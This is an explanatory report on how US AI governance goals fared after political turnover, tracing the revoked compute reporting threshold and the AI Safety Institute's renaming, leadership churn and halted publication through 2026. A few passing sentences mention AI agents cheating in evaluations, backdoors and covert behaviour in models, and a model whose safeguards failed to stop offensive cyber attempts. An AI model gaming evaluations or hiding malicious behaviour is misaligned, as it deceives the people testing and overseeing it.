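# Political turnover and the robustness of AI governance goals

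## What does it mean for an AI governance goal to be robust, and where does politics come in?

AI governance consists of the laws, public institutions, norms and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the research in the field asks what governments and companies should do before the arrival of advanced AI, roughly defined as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasters disagree about when that will be. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that prediction markets and models of computing power pointed to the 2030s, while the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047. Some heads of leading laboratories expected such systems within one to four years.

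Planners who cannot determine when advanced AI will arrive can still choose intermediate goals. These are nearer-term aims, such as founding a government institute to test AI models, that people pursue because they should make the later transition to advanced AI go better. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders, placed such goals between a broad aim like "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" and a particular project. It gave a comparison from global health, where a cheaper malaria vaccine would count as an intermediate goal.

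To compare goals, planners often draw up a scenario matrix, a table of possible futures based on combinations of a few uncertain variables. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, lists the usual variables as how soon advanced AI arrives, how fast it then improves, and how difficult alignment is (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend). Two variables with two values each give four futures. The table below covers these four futures for one goal, the testing institute.

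| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced AI comes soon** | Testers catch the occasional model that criminals could misuse | Testers give the government an independent warning while there is still time to act |
| **Advanced AI comes late** | Tests grow into common standards for a large industry | Years of results show which safety methods fail |

The institute does some good in every cell. By contrast, a ten-year doctoral programme for alignment researchers might be the best investment of all in the bottom right cell, but its students would graduate too late to help in the top row and would hardly be needed in the bottom left cell.

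A robustness screen keeps the goals that do acceptably well in all or most of the scenarios. A goal can pass without being the best in any of them. The testing institute passes and the doctoral programme does not. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) traces this method to Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, who in 2003 favoured options that "perform reasonably well compared to the alternatives across a wide range of plausible scenarios". Their advice is for what they call deep uncertainty, where people can list the possible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the computerised version, which runs a model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions instead of four.

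Sarma and colleagues apply a screen of this kind to current AI policy, without the simulations. They sort policies by how much each depends on when transformative AI arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only on short timelines, where transformative AI is forecast within a few years, while a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense only on long ones. A set of public capacities passes the screen whether transformative AI comes in 2030, in 2050 or through some quite different technology. These are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what the systems can do, and forums for international coordination. The toy example gives much the same result.

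### Usefulness and survival

Every cell of the table assumes that the institute's testers are at work. In the top row that is a modest assumption, because the institute only has to last a few years. In the bottom row it needs funding, staff and access to unreleased models for perhaps twelve years, or three presidential elections in the United States. Mogensen and Thorstad mention an older RAND technique, assumption-based planning, in which planners look for "load-bearing assumptions", meaning those that would make the plan fail if they turned out to be false. The institute's continued existence is one of these assumptions, and the table leaves it out.

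A goal can be assessed on its usefulness and its survival. Usefulness is how much good the policy would do in a given future if it were in force and working. Survival is whether it will be in force and working when that future comes, and a policy's survival probability is the chance that it is still working as intended at a given later date.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the institute has a 70% chance of surviving any one presidential term, independent of the others. Its chance of surviving three terms is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The work in the bottom row of the table would still be just as useful, but about two times in three there would be no testers left to do it. A planner who considered only usefulness would call the institute robust across timelines, while one who also considered survival would call it a decent bet if advanced AI comes soon and a poor one if it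 comes late, unless someone finds a way to make it last.

Adding a scenario in which a later government closes the institute doesn't solve this very well. Every other policy that a government can repeal would fail the same kind of test, so the test wouldn't help in choosing between them. We need to consider how likely each policy is to survive, but that requires probabilities, which robustness methods are designed to avoid. The formal analysis will need to address this conflict.

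There are also reasons not to treat a policy's survival as a simple multiplier of its value. An institute that closes still leaves behind test methods that others can reuse and former staff who take jobs in companies or in the next agency. Lasting a long time is no merit in a policy that has stopped making sense, and a rule that is hard to repeal will probably also be hard for its supporters to correct. Sarma and colleagues rank flexibility and adaptiveness above static investments because they think AI may develop faster than anyone now expects.

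Writers on AI policy do not always keep the two questions separate, partly because the word "robust" covers both. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) applies it to policies and institutions that keep functioning when their underlying assumptions fail. That is close to survival, but the shocks he has in mind are accidents, cyberattacks and models that escape control, and his remedy is a public registry where companies and agencies file their emergency plans in advance. Sarma and colleagues describe their chosen capacities as durable "across paradigm shifts" in the technology. Their review treats politics as one of the constraints on a decision-maker. They come near the survival question once, when they advise spreading the work of checking AI forecasts across universities, civil society, government and international partnerships so that it continues over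 time. But the futures they use to sort policies differ in technology and timing, and could all occur under the same government.

Scenario designers occasionally consider elections. CFG, a Brussels think tank, included the 2024 US presidential election in its first list of 25 variables but not in the nine it used.

### How a policy ends

A reversal occurs when those in power end or redirect a policy. The most visible cause is political turnover, a change in who holds governing power through an election, a resignation or a removal. Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 and that same day revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI.

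A government can also stay in office while the people inside it change. A minister moves to another department, an agency gets a new director, or the one adviser who cared about a programme leaves. Such a change could easily matter more to a small technical office than an election, because few people in any government know what the office does.

Governance goals can also shift because the same people change their minds. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government review of powerful AI models before their release. *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* (Shein, 2026) called this a notable shift from the same administration's hands-off posture. No election had intervened, but the government's membership had changed as well as its opinion, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each contributed. *White House issues executive order on AI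 and cybersecurity*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, refers to months of reported debate inside the administration. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that Trump had put off an earlier signing on 21 May, reportedly after calls from technology executives and from David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's AI adviser.

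The causes matter to a planner because some are easier to predict than others. A planner can count the presidential elections due before a given forecast of advanced AI, but resignations and changes of mind have no set dates. Counting only elections will therefore tend to overestimate how long a policy lasts. Reversals can also restore policies as well as end them, and the June 2026 order brought the government closer to something that safety researchers had wanted.

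What happens to the policy itself also varies, and a simple "did it survive?" hides a good deal.

- **Abolition** is the plain case. The rule or office no longer exists, and a successor who wants it back has to start again.
- **Renaming** may change nothing of substance. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and someone who knew only that fact could not tell whether the testing had stopped.
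- **Change of mission** leaves the office standing and points it at different work. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated its predecessor's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements survived, in some sense. Whether the policy did depends on what the testers now look for.
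- **Loss of staff** is the hardest to see from outside. An institute can keep its name, its budget line and its mission and still be unable to examine a model, because the dozen people who knew how have left.

This is why the definition of survival probability includes the words "working as intended". Applying them requires judgement, since the founders of an office and the people who later run it may intend different things. Here, "intended" refers to the purpose for which supporters originally wanted the goal, so an office that has turned to other work counts as a partial survival at best.

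### What experts wanted in 2023

The Rethink Priorities survey is the most direct attempt to find out which intermediate goals specialists favoured. In October and November 2022, its team wrote to 229 people they believed were knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to the far future. They received 107 replies and published their report in 2023. The team asked what each respondent's "theory of victory" was (the overall plan by which humanity might come through the arrival of transformative AI well), how they would feel about funding each of 53 intermediate goals, which goals were missing from the list, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was.

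The public announcement does not list the highest-rated goals. Rethink Priorities keeps the ratings in a separate folder, with a policy on how readers may share them. A team member later said that the survey predated ChatGPT and the policy opportunities that followed, and that readers might notice some odd omissions.

The available public ranking from the same period comes from a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It asked a somewhat different question, about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), the full paper, reports that 51 of the 92 experts invited from such companies, universities and civil society responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They rated 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average across all 50 was 1.39,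 and no practice averaged below zero.

With agreement that general, the order tells more than the scores. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, their summary of the paper, print the whole list:

| Practice | Rank out of 50 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1 | 1.9 |
| Evaluations for dangerous capabilities | 2 | 1.9 |
| Third-party model audits before deployment | 3 | 1.8 |
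| Red teaming (outsiders attack the model to find flaws) | 5 | 1.8 |
| Registering large training runs with a state actor | 43 | 1.1 |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 46 | 0.9 |

Experts were nearly unanimous that somebody should test powerful models before release, but they were less supportive of notifying a government. On notification, the 25 respondents from companies averaged 0.5 and the 13 academics averaged 1.5, though with groups this small the difference was not statistically significant.

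The paper suggests that registration may have done comparatively badly because respondents were unsure which state actor would be appropriate, which the survey deliberately left open. The survey also didn't specify when the companies should do these things, and the paper suggests that such abstract wording may have increased agreement. These choices were sensible for a study of practices in general, but they mean that the ratings measure usefulness and tell us almost nothing about whether the practices would survive political turnover. An expert could strongly favour registering training runs with the government of May 2023 and feel quite differently about the government of 2025, and the survey could not record that difference.

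### Three US goals, July 2023 to December 2026

Within months of that survey, the US government had taken up versions of several of these ideas. Three serve as test cases here: the compute reporting threshold, which is the amount of training computation above which a developer must report to the government; the federal testing institute, AISI (later CAISI); and the safety pledges that AI companies made to the White House. None had its own statute. A presidential order set the threshold, the institute was an office inside an existing agency, and the pledges were promises rather than legal requirements.

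The main dates are these:

- **July 2023.** Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House, among them to have their models tested before release.
- **October 2023.** President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which sets the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations.
- **November 2023.** The Commerce Department announces AISI, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
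- **August 2024.** OpenAI and Anthropic agree to let AISI test their models.
- **November 2024.** Trump wins the presidential election.
- **January 2025.** Trump takes office and revokes Order 14110.
- **June 2025.** AISI becomes CAISI.
- **April 2026.** Anthropic previews Claude Mythos Preview, a model that, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, can find complicated software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them.
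- **May 2026.** Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with CAISI, which NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* presents as an expansion of earlier work.
- **June 2026.** Trump signs the order on pre-release testing, the examination of new models by government or outside experts before general release. Developers may give the government access up to 30 days early. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* notes that the system is voluntary.
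- **November 2026.** Midterm elections choose a new Congress, which takes its seats in January 2027.
- **December 2026.** Trump has a little over two years of his term left.

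## What became of the compute reporting threshold?

Of the three US goals, the compute reporting threshold ended most clearly. Biden set it in an executive order on 30 October 2023, and Trump revoked the order just under fifteen months later. How much the government lost is less clear. Companies had started to report, but no publicly known model had yet crossed the main threshold, and there were good reasons to doubt that training compute would identify the dangerous models for long.

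### What Biden's order required

Training an AI model takes a vast number of simple arithmetic operations, and a developer can estimate that number before starting. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set out a four-part scheme that used the number to decide who had to report.

1. **Who.** Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broad models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks. The order's examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding software flaws automatically.
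2. **What.** Companies had to report any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack. They had to report who held the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and how they guarded them. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests and describe any safety measures they had taken.
3. **Clusters.** Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, its location and its total power.
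4. **Thresholds.** The Secretary had to define which models and clusters counted, and update the definition regularly. Until then the line stood at 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of proteins. For clusters it was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with fast internal connections.

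The government was worried about dangerous capabilities, but a developer cannot test for those until it has a model. It does know in advance how much compute it will use. The order therefore used the compute threshold as a temporary proxy for capability.

The duty was also limited to reporting information. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told an interviewer that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Carrier Management, 2024). Section 4.2 could help officials judge whether a model was safe, but it gave them no power to hold back one whose test results alarmed them.

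### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

A cluster that just met the reporting line could perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, it would reach the general threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs achieve only part of that theoretical speed. At an assumed 40%, the same run would take about 29 days.

A leading AI chip of 2023 had a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need about 100,000 chips to meet the reporting threshold for clusters, and a single chip would take more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold for training a model.

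Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, publishes estimates for known models. The table compares the thresholds with the estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

| Training run | Operations | Time at peak speed | Time at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | 10^23 | 17 minutes | 42 minutes |
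| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.4 days | 6 days |
| General threshold | 10^26 | 11.6 days | 29 days |
| Grok-3 (estimate) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 53 days | 133 days |

A company with a smaller cluster could still pass 10^26 operations by running it for longer, and would then have had to report the model but not the cluster.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

A president needs statutory authority to demand information from private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law from the Korean War that lets presidents direct industry towards national defence needs, so he could start without Congress. One of its provisions allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the country's defence. An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry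 and Security (BIS) runs such studies.

On 26 January 2024, just within the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The White House announced the new reporting requirement three days later in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). It also announced a draft rule that would require US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained the most powerful models.

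A single survey would soon be out of date, so Commerce proposed a standing regulation in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Every quarter, a company would tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it planned for the next six months, so a notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

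Commerce left the general threshold unchanged and moved biological models to a separate survey, but it changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted some slower clusters, and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, which could have covered others.

Commerce did not propose the rule until more than ten of the order's fifteen months had passed. Public comment closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the change of president. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the rule as not finalised, based on a copy from mid-November. Commerce appears never to have issued a final version.

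### Did anyone report, and had any model crossed the line?

The White House stated in *Key AI Accomplishments* (October 2024) that developers had notified the Department of Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. Commerce said the same. The White House named no companies, and BIS keeps answers to its surveys confidential. Because these statements are an administration's descriptions of its own success, it is hard to judge how complete or useful the reports were.

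At least one model had passed the biological threshold of 10^23 operations. ESM3, a protein model announced in June 2024, used more than 10^24, its developers report in Biohub's *ESM3*. The biological threshold covered only models trained mainly on biological data, so a model trained on an even mixture of biological and other data would have faced only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.

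No publicly known model had passed the general threshold before the revocation. Commerce wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the model and cluster thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, released about a month after the revocation, as the first model estimated to be above 10^26.

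The rule may still have applied to at least one company before it ended. Epoch AI can count a model only once it is publicly known, and training starts earlier, so xAI probably did much of the work on Grok-3 while the order was in force. The reporting duty covered planned and ongoing training, so xAI may well have had to report the run, but whether it did is not public. Most of what Commerce received in 2024 probably concerned plans, computing clusters and tests of models below the threshold.

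### The two January orders

Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day in office through an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which also revoked many of Biden's other measures. The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) that two Biden orders issued earlier that month, one on AI data centres and one on cybersecurity, were still in effect.

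Revoking an order does not automatically cancel what agencies have done under it. On 23 January, Trump therefore signed Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), in which he told his advisers to review every action agencies had taken under the old order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind, as far as the law allowed, any action that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". If an agency could not do this immediately, it had to grant every available exemption until it could.

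*The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (Hunton Andrews Kurth, National Law Review, 2025) leaves open which actions had to stop and whether the revocation affected rules that Commerce and other departments had already made final. There was very little of the reporting duty to dismantle, because the proposed regulation had no legal force. The Defense Production Act and the older delegation to Commerce still existed, so officials could in principle have kept sending surveys, but the president no longer wanted the information.

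### The argument over revocation

Trump's stated reason for revoking the order was that existing AI policies were barriers to American innovation. He also wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Neither reason is specific to compute reporting. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a Mercatus Center brief written shortly before the revocation, argued against the reporting duty in much more detail.

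Her main objection was legal. Presidents had used the Defense Production Act to obtain physical things, from minerals in the 1950s to ventilators in the pandemic. Congress had widened the Act's definition of national defence to include energy, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure, but the government could still use its power to collect information only for the Act's purposes. Mehra thought Biden instead wanted the information to prepare future regulation of AI in general. She expected courts to be sceptical of such a large use of an old emergency law.

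Part of this argument looks weaker when compared with the order's text. Mehra illustrates the purposes of the reporting duty with three passages, on matters such as the labelling of AI content, discrimination and job losses, but all three come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2 has its own stated purpose, to secure reliable AI, "including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure". Commerce later explained the connection, arguing that makers of military equipment were building AI into their products and that the government needed to know whether the underlying models were reliable and safe from sabotage. A judge might still have shared Mehra's suspicion about the real aim, but the order was revoked before any court had ruled on the matter.

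Mehra thought Trump could still lawfully require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if he tied the demand to specific foreign threats. The revocation therefore went further than her legal argument required.

The burden of reporting seems to have been small for the handful of very rich firms involved in 2024. Commerce estimated that its rule would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The estimate covers only the paperwork, and Commerce had an interest in keeping it low. Mehra expected a larger burden, with companies hiring specialists and delaying products, though she noted that dollar figures were not readily available. But section 4.2 imposed no waiting period, so any delay would have come from a company's own caution.

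Mehra and Commerce disagreed about how the reporting duty would affect competition with China. Mehra compared it to a runner tying her shoelaces together before an arms race, while Commerce said the government needed the information to keep American industry competitive. Two months of paperwork would hardly decide such a race. Mehra's objection makes more sense as a worry about later regulation, which is easier when the government knows which companies are training large models.

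The best reason to keep the duty was that officials would learn of a powerful model at the planning stage, perhaps months before its release. They would hear from every developer above the threshold, including those that preferred not to disclose their plans. A high threshold also exempted all other developers. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in its *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that numerical thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, as they are in other areas of law, but help to keep rules narrow.

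### Would the threshold have failed anyway?

If Biden's successor had kept the order, by late 2026 the threshold would probably have covered too many models while missing some that mattered.

The threshold would have caught too many models because training runs kept growing. The compute behind leading systems had been doubling about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), while the threshold stayed fixed. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one), and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a more conservative projection, with a median of 81 by the end of 2028. Both are extrapolations, but under either one, a rule written for a few exceptional models would soon cover much of the industry.

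The threshold would have missed some capable models because better data and better designs can make a model more capable without more computation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore suggests using compute as a first filter to choose which models need a closer look. A model can also do more of its computing after training, while it works on an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. The second model would have used only a hundredth of the training compute that triggered reporting. Some critics raised the problem of measurement while the rule was still a proposal, including Omaar (2024), who objected to its use of compute thresholds in *Comments to the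 Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*.

The government also had no independent way to check the numbers, a weakness that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds in every existing regime. Outsiders can only estimate the compute a model used. When Epoch AI infers it from the model's test scores, the estimate is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so that model could be on either side of the threshold. Cluster reports would at least have given officials a rough check by showing who owned enough hardware for a run of that size.

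Commerce could have fixed much of this. Biden had told it to keep the definition up to date, and it could have raised the threshold or added a test of what models can do. Without such fixes, the threshold would have lost its usefulness over several years, but Trump's revocation ended it in a day. There is little sign that the measurement problem was the reason, and Order 14179 does not mention compute.

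The weakness of compute as a measure may have mattered more afterwards. When the administration resumed oversight of frontier models in June 2026, it chose to identify them with a classified test of cyber capability, as described in Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Hacking was the main worry that spring, so the choice is only modest evidence that officials had given up on compute. Whether a planner's 2023 goal had survived to 2026 depends on how it was worded. The goal "developers report training runs above 10^26 operations" had failed, but "the government learns about dangerous models before their release" had been partly restored, with a different trigger.

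### Federal reporting in late 2026

No federal requirement to report large training runs appears to have replaced section 4.2. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) lists the US threshold as revoked and the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations as in force. Some US states use compute thresholds in their own laws.

The federal arrangement is now the voluntary early access of June 2026, which starts at most 30 days before a model reaches outside organisations (Tolomia, 2026). By then the model is nearly ready for release. Under section 4.2, companies had to report while they were still planning a training run, and owners of large clusters had to tell the government where the clusters were.

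## What became of the US AI Safety Institute?

When Trump revoked Order 14110, he ended compute reporting but left the AI Safety Institute in place. The office still exists in December 2026, under its third name, and has testing agreements with five leading companies, up from two. But it has no permanent director, it has stopped publishing its research, and its officials report informally to the White House. Most of these losses came in 2026, more than a year after the change of president.

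### An office inside NIST

The Commerce Department set up the institute in late 2023 inside NIST, an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It was meant to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI, mainly through tests and guidelines. It had no power to require companies to share their models or to delay a release.

Accounts differ on whether the institute depended on Biden's order. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* credits the order with establishing it. The Conference Board, a business research group, wrote in January 2025 that the institute had a separate legal foundation, though it was unsure whether the new administration would keep it. The Conference Board is probably right, since the institute continued after the order was revoked. But that foundation gave it little protection, because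 Congress had passed no law requiring the institute to exist, and the department that created it could rename it, redirect it or close it.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. According to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release and work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

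The institute did this on very little money. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki and not a strong source, gives an initial budget of $10 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports the same amount as the current yearly allocation, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) counts about $15 million for the year because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The British institute has between $80 million and $90 million.

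### Dismissals and a new name in 2025

After the revocation, the first serious threat to the institute was a general cut in government staff. In February 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts targeted probationary employees, typically those in their first year, whom the government can dismiss more easily. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, thought the cuts might destroy the institute because it was so new that most of its staff were still on probation.

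The institute was also short of leaders who could defend it. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier, and NIST's director had left at the start of the year. It is unclear how many of the institute's staff then lost their jobs, but enough stayed for the work to continue.

Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing. In June 2025 he kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he also said the centre would make sure commercial AI systems remained secure.

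The new mission overlapped a good deal with the old one. Staff would still test models, write guidelines and make voluntary agreements with developers, but they would now concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They would also represent the United States against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Kelly had once emphasised watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can recognise it, but Nextgov does not list it among the new priorities.

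According to the centre's current description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, staff are to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in the systems of foreign adversaries. For models in general, they are to focus on "demonstrable risks", with the same three examples of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The description doesn't mention models escaping their developers' control, a central worry for many AI safety researchers. The wording still allows such work, and the centre's research blog has a post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. So the centre's stated mission has narrowed, though its research may have narrowed less.

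MacKenzie was hopeful at the time. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, he described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission and credited support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public.

### More models to test, and three leaders in four months

On 5 May 2026 Commerce announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. As in 2024, the government could examine models before and after release. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on renegotiated terms that reflected Lutnick's directions and Trump's AI action plan.

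By then the agency said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), a critical commentary, describes them as a public track record. That is probably too generous, since much of the centre's work concerns models that companies have not yet released. The number also doesn't show how thorough each evaluation was, or whether a developer changed anything as a result.

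Later that month Commerce removed the section of its website about the three new agreements, without explanation. Two sources inside or close to the process told Transformer in July that testing continued, so the removal doesn't seem to have ended the agreements.

The centre's leadership was much less steady:

- **April.** Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director and lost the job after four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.
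- **April to July.** Chris Fall replaced him and stayed about three months. Commerce had lost a second director by 20 July, when, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, confirmation of his resignation came.
- **From July.** Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took on the job as acting head alongside his own.

It is unclear why Fall left. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, first wrote that Fall had resigned and then cited public reports that the White House had ousted him. ABC News also reported that he had resigned. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

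### How publication stopped

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Trump's new order on pre-release testing. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays these details.

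The pause was incomplete at first. The centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and in July NIST posted a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But Khanna complained that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's 2025 action plan had directed the centre to research this and publish evaluations as appropriate. By November, according to the Associated Press, the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether.

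There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. Officials worried that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report on what a model can do might help an attacker choose one. That risk would justify withholding methods and the most dangerous findings, but it less clearly justifies withholding every summary, or the results on Chinese propaganda.

Budd (2026), a Republican senator, argued the opposite in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, on 26 June. He said that published findings help independent researchers, and that the centre's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. He asked the two men to let the centre publish as far as possible, even though he supported the administration's aim of protecting critical infrastructure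 and wanted the National Security Agency (NSA) to work with the centre.

Outsiders have had little success learning about the testing by other means. The Information reported around 2 November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that Cairncross's office had declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project. The nonprofit had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and had reached an agreement with the administration in September.

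### Closer to the White House

In the autumn the centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies had still not fully made the change by early December. There is little sign that this second renaming affected the centre's tests.

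A change in who supervised the staff probably mattered more. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so the change in supervision had begun before the June order. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

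On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The story relied on two anonymous former government officials. Critics feared that the centre's findings could be altered or softened to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to Trump might bring the centre more prominence and money.

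No altered finding appears to have come to light, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing one now that publication has stopped. The centre has always belonged to a department whose head answers to the president, so it never had the independence of a court. Its independence depended on officials choosing to leave the scientists alone, and they could interfere without changing any law.

### Scoring the institute

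The table compares the institute before the change of president with the centre as the Associated Press described it in November 2026, in the latest detailed account.

| | Late 2024 | November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Name** | US AI Safety Institute | CAISSI, after changes in June 2025 and autumn 2026 | Lost |
| **Mission** | Science of AI safety and the risks of advanced AI | Security risks, foreign AI and opposition to foreign regulation | Partly kept |
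| **Staff** | Small team of mostly recent hires, with a director | Small team after departures, with an acting head since July 2026 | Weaker at the top, otherwise unclear |
| **Budget** | About $10 million | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Roughly kept |
| **Access to models** | Agreements with two companies, from August 2024 | Agreements with five companies, from May 2026 | Gained |
| **Publication** | Able to publish results | Paused in June 2026, stopped by November | Lost |
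| **Independence** | Supervised through NIST and Commerce | Officials also report informally to the White House | Reduced |

Of the changes in the table, the new name matters little by itself. The loss of publication matters more because it changes who can use the work. The budget is also tighter than the table suggests, because the same $10 million has to cover more companies and more capable models.

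### Did it survive?

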